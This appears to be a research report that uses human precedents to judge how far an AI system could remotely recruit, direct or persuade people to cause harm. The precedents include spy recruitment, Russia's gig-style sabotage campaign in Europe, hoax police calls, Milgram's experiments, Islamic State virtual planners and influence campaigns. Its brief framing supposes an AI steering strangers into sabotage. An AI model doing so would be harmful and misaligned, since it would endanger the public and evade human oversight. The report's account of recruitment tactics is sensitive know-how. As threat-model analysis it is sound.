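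Long spying careers have become rarer too. In the earliest group, 37 per cent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1990. Herbig finds this encouraging for those who catch spies, but the figures may overstate the fall. The study could not include someone who began in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015, while there had been decades to catch a similar spy from the 1950s.

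Colleagues do not reliably report warning signs. In a 1994 poll sponsored by PERSEREC, half of Americans said they would immediately report a co-worker who broke security rules, and half said they would first tell the person to stop. Staff with security clearances have a duty to report such behaviour, but at the time they very rarely did. In later focus groups, people said they were reluctant to report colleagues but would do so if the behaviour was serious and clearly related to security. When a handler starts with harmless requests, colleagues see little behaviour of that kind.

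### Do recruiters persuade people or find them?

The simplest evidence that recruiters mostly find people who are already willing is that volunteers outnumbered people recruited by a foreign service by about two to one in Herbig's study. Many of the 209 also had troubles that no foreign service had caused. At least 68 were reportedly struggling with debt, 20 had marital problems, and for 16 a conflict at work or in their personal life seems to have set off the spying. Herbig describes a common pattern in which a problem builds up over months until another blow, such as one more lawyer's bill in a divorce, makes espionage look like a way out.

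Intelligence services act as if some potential recruits are already close to a decision. RUSI's *Poking the Bear* describes CIA videos that appeal to Russians disillusioned with their government, which wouldn't make sense otherwise. Similarly, in the petition experiments with AI models, signatures rose mainly among people who already supported the cause.

Still, debt and unhappiness are poor predictors of who will spy. Herbig's study has no comparison group, and huge numbers of Americans with debts and bad marriages never volunteer to spy. A recruiter who assumed an official would spy just because he owed money would nearly always be wrong, which is one reason assessment takes so long.

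The argument that persuasion matters rests mainly on what happens after first contact. Ames set out to sell a limited amount of information once and ended up giving away almost everything. Bergersen was not motivated by ideology and had no known wish to help China, but Kuo's friendship, money and lies about Taiwan were enough to recruit him. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* suggests that a long recruitment can itself create loyalty, and describes an officer who prayed with a religious agent in a country that did not allow religion. Friends and relatives recruited another 30 of the Americans in Herbig's study, presumably helped by trust that a foreign officer would have needed years to build.

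Recruiters seem to depend on finding people whose beliefs, needs or resentments already make them open to an approach. The recruiters' skill affects how much those people hand over and how long they continue. Gast is an exception, and there may be others who were never caught. But there are few good precedents for recruiting one particular official who is solvent, content and loyal.

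## How have strangers been directed to commit harm from a distance?

A handler who recruits someone to set a fire, rather than steal a secret, may never need to meet them. Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have accused it of hiring people online for arson, vandalism and bombings across the continent. Russia denies this. The campaign is the closest human precedent for what an AI system could do with only text and money.

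### Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe

On the night of 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment meant for Ukraine, and filmed the fire. The video went to Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old who was in touch with the Russian paramilitary organisation Wagner through the messaging app Telegram. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that, according to the British investigation, the three did not know they were working for Russia.

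Russia turned to such people partly because European governments had expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers who were working under diplomatic cover. European officials told the Financial Times that former Wagner recruiters, who had once signed up fighters in poor Russian regions, were now looking for Europeans short of money (The Moscow Times, 2026). CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025) describes a move from the KGB's highly trained operatives towards sheer numbers. Richterova, Grossfeld and colleagues, in *Russian Sabotage in the Gig-Economy Era*, compare the result to the gig economy, in which people pick up single jobs through an app.

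The most detailed public count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France. The researchers think Russia chooses which countries to target mainly by their support for Ukraine. They also identified 172 perpetrators, about 95 per cent of whom were ordinary citizens with no formal tie to Russian intelligence. About half of the perpetrators had travelled to the country for the job and left right after it. Of the 172, 44 (26 per cent) had criminal records, for crimes from petty offences to murder, and eleven were under 18.

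Money was the main motive, and all but one of the 172 people in the data wanted payment, including those who sympathised with the Kremlin. Only 26 clearly supported the Kremlin, and almost all of them knew whom they were working for. Traditional spies have more varied motives, perhaps because keeping up a secret life for years requires a stronger reason than taking a risk for one night.

Roughly 90 per cent acted with at least one other person, and friends did some of the recruiting, especially of young people. A handler may therefore need to find only one willing person, who then recruits others the handler could not have persuaded or even found.

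Recruiters often start with a small job, such as photographing a building for a little money. If that goes well, the tasks and payments grow, sometimes ending in major arson or a bombing. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* describes a workshop in Warsaw where investigators and researchers compared what recruits were paid and offered. Most payments ran from a few hundred to a few thousand euros. Recruiters had offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. They often offered Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offered people in Western Europe.

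### How complete is the count?

To attribute a fire to Russia, investigators have to identify who lit it, find who paid or instructed the arsonist, and connect that person to a Russian service. Evidence for any of these steps can be missing. A German security official told reporters for OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024) that recruits often don't know whether they are working for a secret service or for organised crime, and that long chains of middlemen make attribution difficult.

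Incidents often come to light late. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its February 2026 update, 29 had happened before the newly monitored period, most of them in 2024, and had become public only when an investigation ended or new evidence appeared. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but rarely identified the perpetrators. The figure of 151 is therefore best read as a minimum, especially for recent months.

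The count could also be too high, because some fires blamed on Russia may have been ordinary crimes. Countries on NATO's eastern flank blame Russia faster and more openly than many Western European governments do, so differences between countries partly reflect how willing each is to accuse it. The total also mixes very different acts, from sticking pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe to blowing up a railway line. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that counted only arson and serious sabotage, found a steep rise from a very low base, with two cases in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024.

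### Damage, failures and arrests

The largest fire destroyed Marywilska 44, a Warsaw shopping centre with nearly 1,200 small shops, in May 2024. That summer, parcels sent from Lithuania blew up at DHL depots in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham, which led cargo operators and aviation authorities to tighten their procedures. In November 2025, saboteurs blew up part of a railway line in eastern Poland that carries supplies to Ukraine. One train narrowly missed the broken section. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* reports that the damage affected two trains, one of them carrying passengers. None of these attacks killed anyone.

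ICCT's first report, which covered the period to July 2025, classed 89 of 110 incidents as successful and 21 as foiled, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. That 81 per cent success rate leaves out most of the ways a plan can fail, because someone who takes a first payment and disappears, or who agrees to start a fire and then loses their nerve, creates no incident to count. An Estonian security expert quoted by OCCRP called the recruitment "trash fishing" because so few approaches succeed, but said it costs very little.

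Some recruits also fail at the scene. In September 2024 a network working for the GRU, Russian military intelligence, twice tried to burn the premises of a Lithuanian company that makes military equipment for Ukraine. The second team had travelled from Spain and could not get the equipment to catch fire.

Failure matters less to a sponsor who mainly wants to frighten people. RUSI's workshop participants thought even unsuccessful attacks could spread fear, use up police time and show how quickly the authorities respond. A spokeswoman for Estonia's security service said much the same to OCCRP. The Russian campaign can therefore tolerate a failure rate that would ruin an operation meant to cause mass death, since these effects would not achieve that operation's aim.

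Police have arrested many of the recruits. In October 2025, British courts sentenced five men for the London warehouse fire, and courts in Poland and Lithuania convicted four Ukrainians over sabotage in Poland and the Baltic states. The handlers are usually out of reach in Russia. Prosecutors who cannot prove a link to Russia may charge a recruit only with arson or vandalism, and RUSI thinks the resulting sentences are too light to deter others.

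### From one-off recruits to organised cells

Poland's Internal Security Agency, the ABW, reported in May 2026 that Russian services had relied mainly on "one-off agents" found online in 2023, but had put more effort over the next two years into complex cells built on organised crime networks. They preferred recruits who had been soldiers, militia members or Wagner mercenaries, and they trained more operatives in Russia to use weapons and explosives. The agency concluded that the services now accepted that people might die, especially in plots that could have caused air or rail disasters.

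A plot against Leipzig/Halle Airport three months later fits this description. German investigators found a drone with a detonator near a Ukrainian transport plane on 5 August 2026. The attackers had planned to use three drones, but two were destroyed on take-off, and investigators believe only a faulty detonator kept the third from exploding. One suspect is a Belarusian whom police also suspect of setting fire to a shop in Łódź in 2024. The other is a Russian who flew to Berlin from Turkey, and German security agencies believe he is a GRU officer who oversaw the preparations, according to The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026). Russia apparently wanted an officer present for an attack this difficult.

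The simplest explanation for the change is that untrained strangers can burn an unguarded warehouse but can't do much more. The railway attack supports this. One of the three Ukrainians who carried it out reportedly had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed bombing of a factory in Ukraine. Russia also tends to pay its ideological supporters more than other recruits, arguably because they are willing to attempt more sophisticated attacks.

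But the ABW might also be seeing more organisation because it is looking harder. It opened 48 espionage investigations in 2025, up from six in 2022, and a bigger investigation is more likely to discover that a supposed loner had accomplices. A change in tactics could equally be a response to arrests and public warnings, which make advertising openly on Telegram riskier. ICCT's data do not suggest that Russia has given up on cheap recruits.

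Some researchers doubt that Russia's "disposable" agents were ever as disposable as the name suggests. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 of them and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations and over a quarter had worked in several countries. *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, argues that Soviet services also recruited untrained people and directed some of them by radio, hoping that a few would become valuable. Masaji Shii, a Japanese prisoner of war whom the Soviets recruited and sent home, later got a job as a linguist with US Army counterintelligence.

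On this view, the first job is a cheap test. For a few hundred euros, a recruiter learns whether someone will follow instructions, keep quiet and come back for more work, which a recruiter of diplomats might spend months trying to learn. "Disposable" then describes how little protection the recruits get, not how often Russia uses them. If so, Russia moved from amateurs to organised cells partly by keeping the recruits who passed.

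### Recruitment in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia each accuse the other of using threats to recruit its citizens for sabotage. The two countries are at war with each other, and neither account has had much independent scrutiny.

Ukraine's security service, the SSU (2026), claims that it and the police uncovered dozens of attempts in 2026 in which Russian operatives posed as Ukrainian law enforcement officers. By its account, the operatives sent people forged summonses and threatened to prosecute them for invented offences, such as buying medicine from Russian websites. They then offered to drop the case in exchange for a task, such as following someone, carrying a parcel or setting fire to an army vehicle. Sometimes they took money instead. The figure counts attempts the authorities discovered and does not show how many people carried out an attack.

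Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) makes a similar claim about Ukraine. Meduza's *FSB says Ukrainian intelligence is recruiting Russians for sabotage* reports the agency's statement that Russian authorities had detained 46 users of a Telegram dating bot, aged 12 to 22, in 16 regions since July 2025. Russian investigators claim that Ukrainian operatives posed as young women to befriend teenagers and got them to click on a malicious link or reveal their location. They say other operatives then pretended to be Russian officials and pressed the teenagers into arson or attacks on police. *Blurring Terrorism and War* (Pakhomenko, 2026) examines the political misuse of Russian counter-terrorism law. That misuse is a good reason not to treat an FSB count of detainees as a count of Ukrainian recruits.

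Still, the two enemies describe nearly the same trick, in which an operative pretends to have power over someone frightened and alone, then offers a way out. If the claims are even partly true, coercion is much more common here than among the American spies in Herbig's study. That would make sense, because coerced people make poor long-term spies due to their resentment, which hardly matters to a handler who needs someone to set only one fire. The threat can also be fake, and forging a convincing summons is easier than discovering an affair to use as blackmail.

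### People who did not know what they were doing

On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport and smeared the nerve agent VX on his face. He died soon afterwards. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought they were making another prank video, and that men posing as producers had paid them for weeks to play similar tricks on strangers. Huong went back to the airport two days later, and the police arrested her there.

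No court determined what the women knew. A Malaysian judge found the evidence strong enough for the murder trial to continue, and prosecutors noted that both women had hurried to wash their hands. But in 2019 the prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, and Huong pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of causing injury. Both went home that spring. Four North Korean suspects had left Malaysia on the day of the killing, and North Korea denied involvement.

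If the women were telling the truth, the men who ran the plan avoided the hardest problem in recruitment, because they didn't have to persuade anyone to kill. But they still met the women in person, rehearsed with them and were at the airport on the day. They also needed a nerve agent, which required the resources of a state to obtain.

On 2 April 2023, Darya Trepova gave a statuette to Vladlen Tatarsky, a pro-war Russian blogger, at an event in a St Petersburg café. It exploded, killing him and injuring dozens of others. Trepova said she had been following instructions from people she knew online and had thought the statuette contained a listening device. A Russian court did not accept that and sentenced her to 27 years in prison. Russia blamed Ukrainian intelligence, which did not claim responsibility.

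Unlike the women in Kuala Lumpur, Trepova admitted knowing that she was helping with something secret and illegal. She opposed the war, which gave her a political reason to help, and she may have been wrong only about how serious the act was. Deceiving a sympathiser about one crucial fact is probably easier than inventing a television programme. A recruit who knows that the task is secret and illegal also has a reason to hide it from friends who might have warned them.

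### Obeying a voice on the telephone

From the early 1990s until 2004, one or more callers pretending to be police officers phoned US fast-food restaurants and accused an employee of theft. They told the manager to detain and strip-search the employee while they stayed on the line. About 70 reported calls succeeded, in some 30 states. The callers offered the managers nothing and had no power over them beyond a claimed title and a confident manner.

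The best-documented call was to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004, and lasted more than three hours. An assistant manager followed the caller's instructions, then asked her fiancé to take over guarding an 18-year-old employee, whom he sexually assaulted on the caller's orders. The call ended only after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then rang her boss, whom the caller claimed to have on another line, and learned that her boss had been asleep. The fiancé went to prison. A jury acquitted the Florida prison guard whom police had accused of making the calls.

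The restaurant calls show that a caller can persuade some ordinary people to do terrible things. They don't show what share of people would do them, because nobody recorded how many managers hung up. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had tried to measure something like that share at Yale University in 1961 and 1962.

Milgram paid local people, nearly all of them men, $4.50 to take part in what he said was a study of memory. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer. The switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner was acting and received no shocks, but in the standard version the teacher could hear him protest, demand to be let out and finally go silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used a fixed series of prompts to tell him to go on. Milgram counted as obedient only those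 who reached 450 volts.

Milgram then changed one feature of the experiment at a time, usually with 40 new participants. Most of the results below appear in Macmillan's *Table 9.3 Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions* and JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority*.

| Condition | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant helped | 92.5% |
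| Standard version, learner in another room | 62.5–65% |
| Ordinary office building instead of Yale | 47.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant had to touch the learner | 30% |
| Experimenter gave orders by telephone | 20.5–23%, depending on the account |
| Participant chose the voltage | 2.5% |

Obedience fell by about two-thirds when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Some participants told him they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest-voltage switch. In another variation, participants who had defied him over the telephone often obeyed once he walked back into the room.

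Distance from the victim had the opposite effect. People obeyed more the further they were from the learner, and almost everyone went along when somebody else pressed the switch. A saboteur who sets fire to an empty warehouse at night is far from both the handler and any victim. Milgram's results suggest that the first distance makes obedience less likely and the second makes it more likely. Judging by the table, minor supporting jobs should worry people most, because a driver or a lookout can feel that someone else is doing the harm.

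Just over half of Milgram's participants told him afterwards that they had fully believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues later found in his records that those who believed this were more likely to stop, so the headline obedience figure probably exaggerates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger. The experimenter also strayed from his script and sometimes pushed participants much harder than the published account suggested.

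Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith offer another explanation for why Milgram's participants continued, which is that they thought they were helping with something worthwhile. Recruits with political motives said roughly the same about themselves. More participants obeyed in the conditions where they were likely to identify with the experimenter and his scientific aims, and telling them bluntly that they had no choice worked badly. Personal ties could outweigh this motive. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* (2014) describes a variation in which each participant brought a friend who played the learner, and only three of 20 continued to the end.

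The effect of distance on obedience has held up better than most of Milgram's headline claims. Across 23 of his conditions, with 780 participants, obedience was lower when the experimenter was further away. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a newer experiment in which Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four conditions. They stopped at the tenth switch (150 volts) for ethical reasons. People again obeyed more when the person giving the orders was nearby.

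Remote orders can still cause harm. If one person in five obeys a telephone call, a caller who rings twenty people can expect four to obey. The rate for arson would be far lower, because Milgram's participants had volunteered, had met the experimenter and believed a famous university had approved the study. But the hoax caller needed only one manager to believe him, and could try another restaurant whenever somebody hung up.

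### Islamic State's virtual planners

Members of Islamic State, the jihadist group that controlled much of Syria and Iraq in the mid-2010s, used messaging apps to direct attacks by people they had never met. Researchers call these members virtual planners. They encouraged sympathisers, discussed targets, gave technical advice and sometimes introduced recruits to one another. They seldom needed to offer money, because the people who wrote to them already wanted to fight for the cause.

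Several of these attacks killed people. In July 2016 two 19-year-olds murdered a priest, Jacques Hamel, in a church in Normandy. They had met only days before through the Telegram network around Rachid Kassim, a French planner in Islamic State territory. The deadliest attack involving a remote contact was probably in December that year, when Anis Amri drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market and killed 12 people. Amri had exchanged messages with an Islamic State member until shortly before the attack, but he also knew extremists in Germany in person, so the attack cannot be attributed to the messages alone.

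Many plots failed or did limited harm. In September 2016, a group of women in touch with Kassim left a car full of gas cylinders near Notre-Dame in Paris but failed to set it alight. That July, two attackers in Germany who had been receiving instructions by chat injured about 20 people, but only the attackers died. Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens and Seamus Hughes, researchers at George Washington University, counted 38 plots and attacks inspired by Islamic State in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, at least eight of which involved contact with a virtual planner. Most of those eight or more ended in arrest. In the best-known attack that went ahead, in Garland, Texas, two gunmen wounded a security guard before police shot them dead.

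The most dangerous plot was in Sydney in July 2017. An Islamic State planner had bomb parts posted from Turkey to two brothers. They hid the finished bomb in the luggage of a third brother, who was about to fly to Abu Dhabi and apparently knew nothing about it. The bag never got onto the plane, apparently because it exceeded the airline's weight limit. The planner came close to killing hundreds of people remotely, using two willing recruits and one unwitting one, but had to send bomb parts as well as advice.

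The team that killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015 planned the attack together, and most of its members had fought or trained in Syria. No attack directed only by message killed nearly as many people. Air strikes reportedly killed the virtual planners Kassim and Junaid Hussain, a Briton who had been in contact with one of the Garland gunmen. Virtual planning declined as the group lost its territory.

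### What distance costs a handler

Working remotely lets handlers recruit people from far away, and faster than if they had to meet each one in person. RUSI's *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries* (2026) quotes a commentator who observed that handlers need not even be in the same time zone as their recruits. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes a Cuban-born dance teacher in Russia who is said to have recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries during 2024.

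The drawback of working from a distance is that the handler doesn't know who is at the other end. OCCRP and its partners invented an Estonian land surveyor with a fake identity document, and used this persona to write to a Telegram account that had advertised at least eight times on a channel with 550,000 subscribers. The recruiter was soon discussing arson and murder with a reporter. An undercover police officer could have done the same, and in the United States some of the people Islamic State planners advised were also talking to FBI informants.

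Judging what a recruit can do is also harder. The recruiter showed some awareness of the problem by asking about military experience and requesting a practice video. He was also disappointed that the invented surveyor was working alone. But he had no target to suggest, and when the surveyor said he didn't know of any fuel depots, the recruiter told him to find some. He had to rely on the recruit for local knowledge, and a real recruit might have chosen a target of no value to Russia.

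Even a keen recruit may carry out a task at the wrong time. In messages shown at the London warehouse trial, the Wagner contact complained that Earl's group had started the fire without his approval, which would make it impossible to pay them. An officer who met Earl every week would probably have known what he was about to do.

The handler also has to find out whether the job was done. Recruits send videos, but videos can mislead. The recruiters themselves passed off old footage of industrial accidents as sabotage in their advertisements. After the attempted arson in Lithuania, the network sent a Cuban citizen to look at the damage. Every such check involves another person who has to be paid and might talk.

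Recruits have little reason to trust the handler. The teenager who burned an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 had been promised €10,000 and got a used car. Other recruits received nothing. A handler can safely cheat someone they will never need again, but doing so loses the loyalty that made some earlier spies so productive. An unpaid saboteur also has less reason to keep quiet after an arrest.

Messages and payments also leave records that a conversation in person does not. In one case attributed to the GRU, analysts traced payments of about $1,000 each to three saboteurs in Europe back to a single account. A handler can reduce some of these problems by putting a trusted person near the recruits, as Russia seems to have done in Leipzig. That person can choose the target, check the equipment and calm people down, but can also leave traces. German investigators now have the suspected officer's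 name and a record of his flights.

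## What have influence campaigns aimed at the public achieved?

A handler who pays someone to set fire to a building can usually find out whether it burned. People who run influence campaigns find it much harder to tell whether they have changed anyone's mind, and they have good reason to tell their superiors that they succeeded. A large audience doesn't prove success, because someone can see a false story without believing it, or believe it mainly because they already distrusted whoever it accuses.

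### The Soviet story about AIDS

In September 1985 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent its Bulgarian counterpart a telegram about its campaign to convince people abroad that AIDS came from secret American biological weapons experiments that had got out of control. The telegram appears in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, by the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring. The United States had recently accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty that bans such weapons. According to Thomas Rid's *Active Measures* (2020), a history of disinformation, the KGB wanted to turn that accusation back on the United States.

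The story was in print before the KGB used it. In 1983, when doctors could not yet explain AIDS, an American gay activist suggested in a community newspaper that his own government was behind it. That July the Patriot, an Indian newspaper that the Soviet Union had helped to fund, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, that blamed the Pentagon. Rid estimates that about 80 per cent of the letter was fact, including scandalous American experiments from earlier decades. Hardly anyone noticed the letter, and Thomas Boghardt calls it "a dud" in his article on the campaign in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2009).

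A Soviet weekly revived the claim in October 1985, when far more people feared AIDS. Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, then became the campaign's best advocate. He argued that scientists at Fort Detrick, a US Army laboratory in Maryland, had made the virus by combining two others. Soviet and East German officers handed out his paper at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe in 1986, and newspapers in 25 African countries reported it. On 30 March 1987 the presenter of CBS Evening News told about 15 million American viewers that a Soviet military publication blamed the disease on a US Army laboratory, but added that the article offered no hard evidence. By the end of that year the story had appeared in more than 200 periodicals in 80 countries.

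Boghardt also collected later surveys of what Americans believed.

| Year | People surveyed | Belief about AIDS | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Americans | Definitely or probably created deliberately in a government laboratory | 15% |
| 1997 | African Americans | True or possibly true that someone created it in a laboratory to infect black people | 29% |
| 2005 | African Americans | Man-made | Nearly 50% |
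| 2005 | African Americans | Came from a government laboratory | Over 25% |
| 2005 | African Americans | Created and spread by the CIA | 12% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the questions and the groups differ. They also don't show how many people got the idea from Soviet propaganda and how many got it elsewhere. Many African Americans already had reason to suspect their government. In the Tuskegee study, for example, the US Public Health Service had left several hundred black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease progress.

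Boghardt accepts that the campaign cannot account for all of this belief, but argues that whoever makes the first claim about an event has a large advantage over those who later deny it. That argument is weak here because activists made the accusation before the KGB did, and the KGB's first attempt failed. The mention of Fort Detrick is better evidence of the campaign's influence. Selvage and Nehring credit the KGB with popularising the laboratory's part in the story, so a later version that names it probably owes something to Soviet propaganda, at least indirectly. The KGB seems to have influenced which conspiracy theory people believed, but nobody knows how many of them would have believed no conspiracy theory at all without the campaign.

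The services that ran the campaign were poor judges of its success. Erhard Geissler spent more than five years searching the archives of East Germany's Stasi, and *Disinformation squared*, his paper with Sprinkle, reports that the earliest Stasi document to mention the story dates from 1986, when publications around the world had already described it. The Stasi did not direct Segal and had trouble keeping track of what he was doing, yet it credited itself with successes it had not achieved. The campaign's popular name, Operation INFEKTION, comes from a former Stasi officer whose office had no direct part in it, and its name in the surviving files is "Denver". However, about 90 per cent of the Stasi's foreign intelligence files are missing, so the Stasi's full role may never be known.

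Rid reaches a similar view of the KGB, which considered the campaign a major success although it had not started the story and could not stop it. He writes that by the late 1980s such operations were "highly active and nearly impossible to measure", which let the agencies claim credit for events they had barely influenced.

The campaign also created a problem for the Soviet Union. AIDS began to spread there, and Soviet scientists wanted to work with the Americans their government was accusing. In October 1987, a week after the US Secretary of State complained to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Academy of Sciences publicly disowned the theory. The Soviets had also aimed the story at countries with American bases, hoping local people would want the troops to leave, but there is no sign that any troops left because of it.

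The worst effects may have been unintended harm to people's health. Research in the United States and South Africa has linked belief in AIDS conspiracy theories to risky sex, avoiding HIV tests and not keeping to treatment. If the beliefs caused even a small part of that behaviour, people died because of them. But a general mistrust of doctors could produce both the beliefs and the behaviour.

The Stasi's effect is much easier to see in a case where it needed to influence only two people. In 1972 the West German opposition called a parliamentary vote to remove Chancellor Willy Brandt, whom East Germany wanted to keep in office. Pomerantsev recounts in a review of Rid's book that the Stasi got two members to abstain, partly by bribing them, and the opposition fell two votes short.

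### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg, closely linked to the Russian government, whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Before the 2016 US presidential election they posted material meant to divide Americans and help Donald Trump. Facebook later told Congress that it might have shown some of this material to as many as 126 million people. Many commentators took such numbers as a sign that the agency had influenced the result.

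Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. Nearly 1,500 Americans let the researchers link their survey answers to their Twitter accounts, so the researchers could count how many posts from the agency and other Russian influence accounts might have appeared in each person's feed. The respondents described their political views in April and October 2016 and reported after the election whether and how they had voted.

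Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian material and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Just 1 per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the most exposed were mostly strong Republicans, who were very likely to vote for Trump anyway. Users' feeds also contained far more material from ordinary news organisations and American politicians than from the Russians.

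An earlier study of Twitter users surveyed in late 2017 had reached much the same result. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes that study and a working paper that found the opposite. In the working paper, users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's accounts contacted them. But this evidence was only correlational, and changes in how people tweet don't show that their votes changed.

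The null result has limits. One per cent of 1,500 people is 15, so the study included very few of the people the campaign reached most. It covered only Twitter, not Facebook, Instagram or the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, so they had to adjust statistically for differences between people who saw many Russian posts and people who saw few.

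A more basic problem is that the election was too close for a survey of 1,500 people to detect a shift that could have decided it. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, by fewer than 80,000 votes out of almost 14 million, or about half a percentage point. The study is good evidence that Russian tweets did not change large numbers of minds, but it cannot rule out a shift that small.

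Other figures cast doubt on even a small effect from the tweets. Rid calculates that the agency produced less than 0.05 per cent of all election-related posts on Twitter, and that only 8.4 per cent of its activity concerned the election. Much of the rest was meant to build an audience. Martirosyan (2020), in *The Dark Arts of Disinformation Through a Historical Lens*, quotes these figures along with Rid's view that American politicians and journalists did more for the campaign than the trolls did. When Democrats in Congress published the agency's advertisements, the press reproduced them for a far larger audience. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the campaign may have had effects they did not measure. For instance, Americans who came to think that Russia had chosen their president might trust the next election less.

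### Do professional campaigns do any better?

The agency's staff were foreigners who wrote in a second language about a country many of them had never visited. American campaigns know the voters far better, spend much more and can send canvassers to their doors. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 40 field experiments in which researchers randomly chose which voters a campaign would contact and compared them with voters it left alone. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero, as it was in nine further experiments that Kalla and Broockman ran themselves.

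Contact several months before an election was an exception. It could change people's preferences, but the effect had worn off by election day, as Mother Jones noted in its account of the findings. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure persuasion straight after a conversation, as many tests of AI persuaders do.

Another exception came from careful targeting. Working America, a campaign group linked to the trade unions, ran early experiments to find which kinds of voters would respond, then concentrated on them. In one state this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017). That is a large effect by the standards of this research. Much of the gain came from finding the right people, as it does in recruiting spies.

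Campaigns could still matter despite an average effect of zero, because these experiments measure the effect of adding one more leaflet or visit to an election already full of messages from both sides. They don't show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning. Most voters in a general election also know which party they prefer, and the party name on the ballot paper reminds them. Campaigns have had more success in primaries and referendums, where party labels help voters less.

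### Hate radio in Rwanda

The strongest evidence that propaganda can contribute to mass killing comes from Rwanda. Between April and July 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the murder of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), urged listeners to take part and sometimes broadcast the names and locations of people to kill.

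The radio station RTLM might have been most popular where people already hated Tutsi, so comparing its listeners with other Rwandans would be misleading. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) instead compares similar, nearby villages where reception differed because hills blocked the signal to some of them. If these differences in reception are accidents of the landscape, a difference in violence between the villages is probably due to the radio. The study measures violence by the number of people later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide.

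Villages with better reception had more perpetrators, among both militia members and ordinary civilians. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the broadcasts, roughly 10 per cent of all participation. Militia violence also rose in villages close to those with good reception, and these spillovers account for more of the militia violence than the direct effect. A militia that gained members in one village could presumably attack the next.

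The estimate has attracted several objections. Radio reception may be a bad measure of listening, because in a poor country many people within range had no working radio. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of violence, because courts depend on witnesses, and a village where the killers left few survivors might produce fewer cases. The hills could also affect violence directly, since a village that is hard for a radio signal to reach may be hard for a militia to reach. The study tries to adjust for such differences but cannot do so completely.

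The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed more than 200 convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons. Most said that local leaders or groups of men had come and told them to join in, and few said that the radio had persuaded them. Prisoners may not know what influenced them, or may prefer to blame someone else for forcing them. But their accounts are compatible with the estimate that the radio caused 10 per cent of the participation. They also fit the finding about spillovers, because men whom the radio had encouraged could have recruited others who had never heard it.

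### Why the effects differ so much

Competition between sources is probably part of the explanation. Lanoszka, in *Disinformation in International Security*, studied Russian disinformation in the Baltic states, where he thought it was especially likely to work. He concludes that people have exaggerated its strategic effects. Governments have reason to doubt anything an adversary tells them, leaders and citizens interpret new claims through their existing prejudices, and the target country can take countermeasures. A Russian post about Hillary Clinton in 2016 faced all of these obstacles and also competed with thousands of American posts about her.

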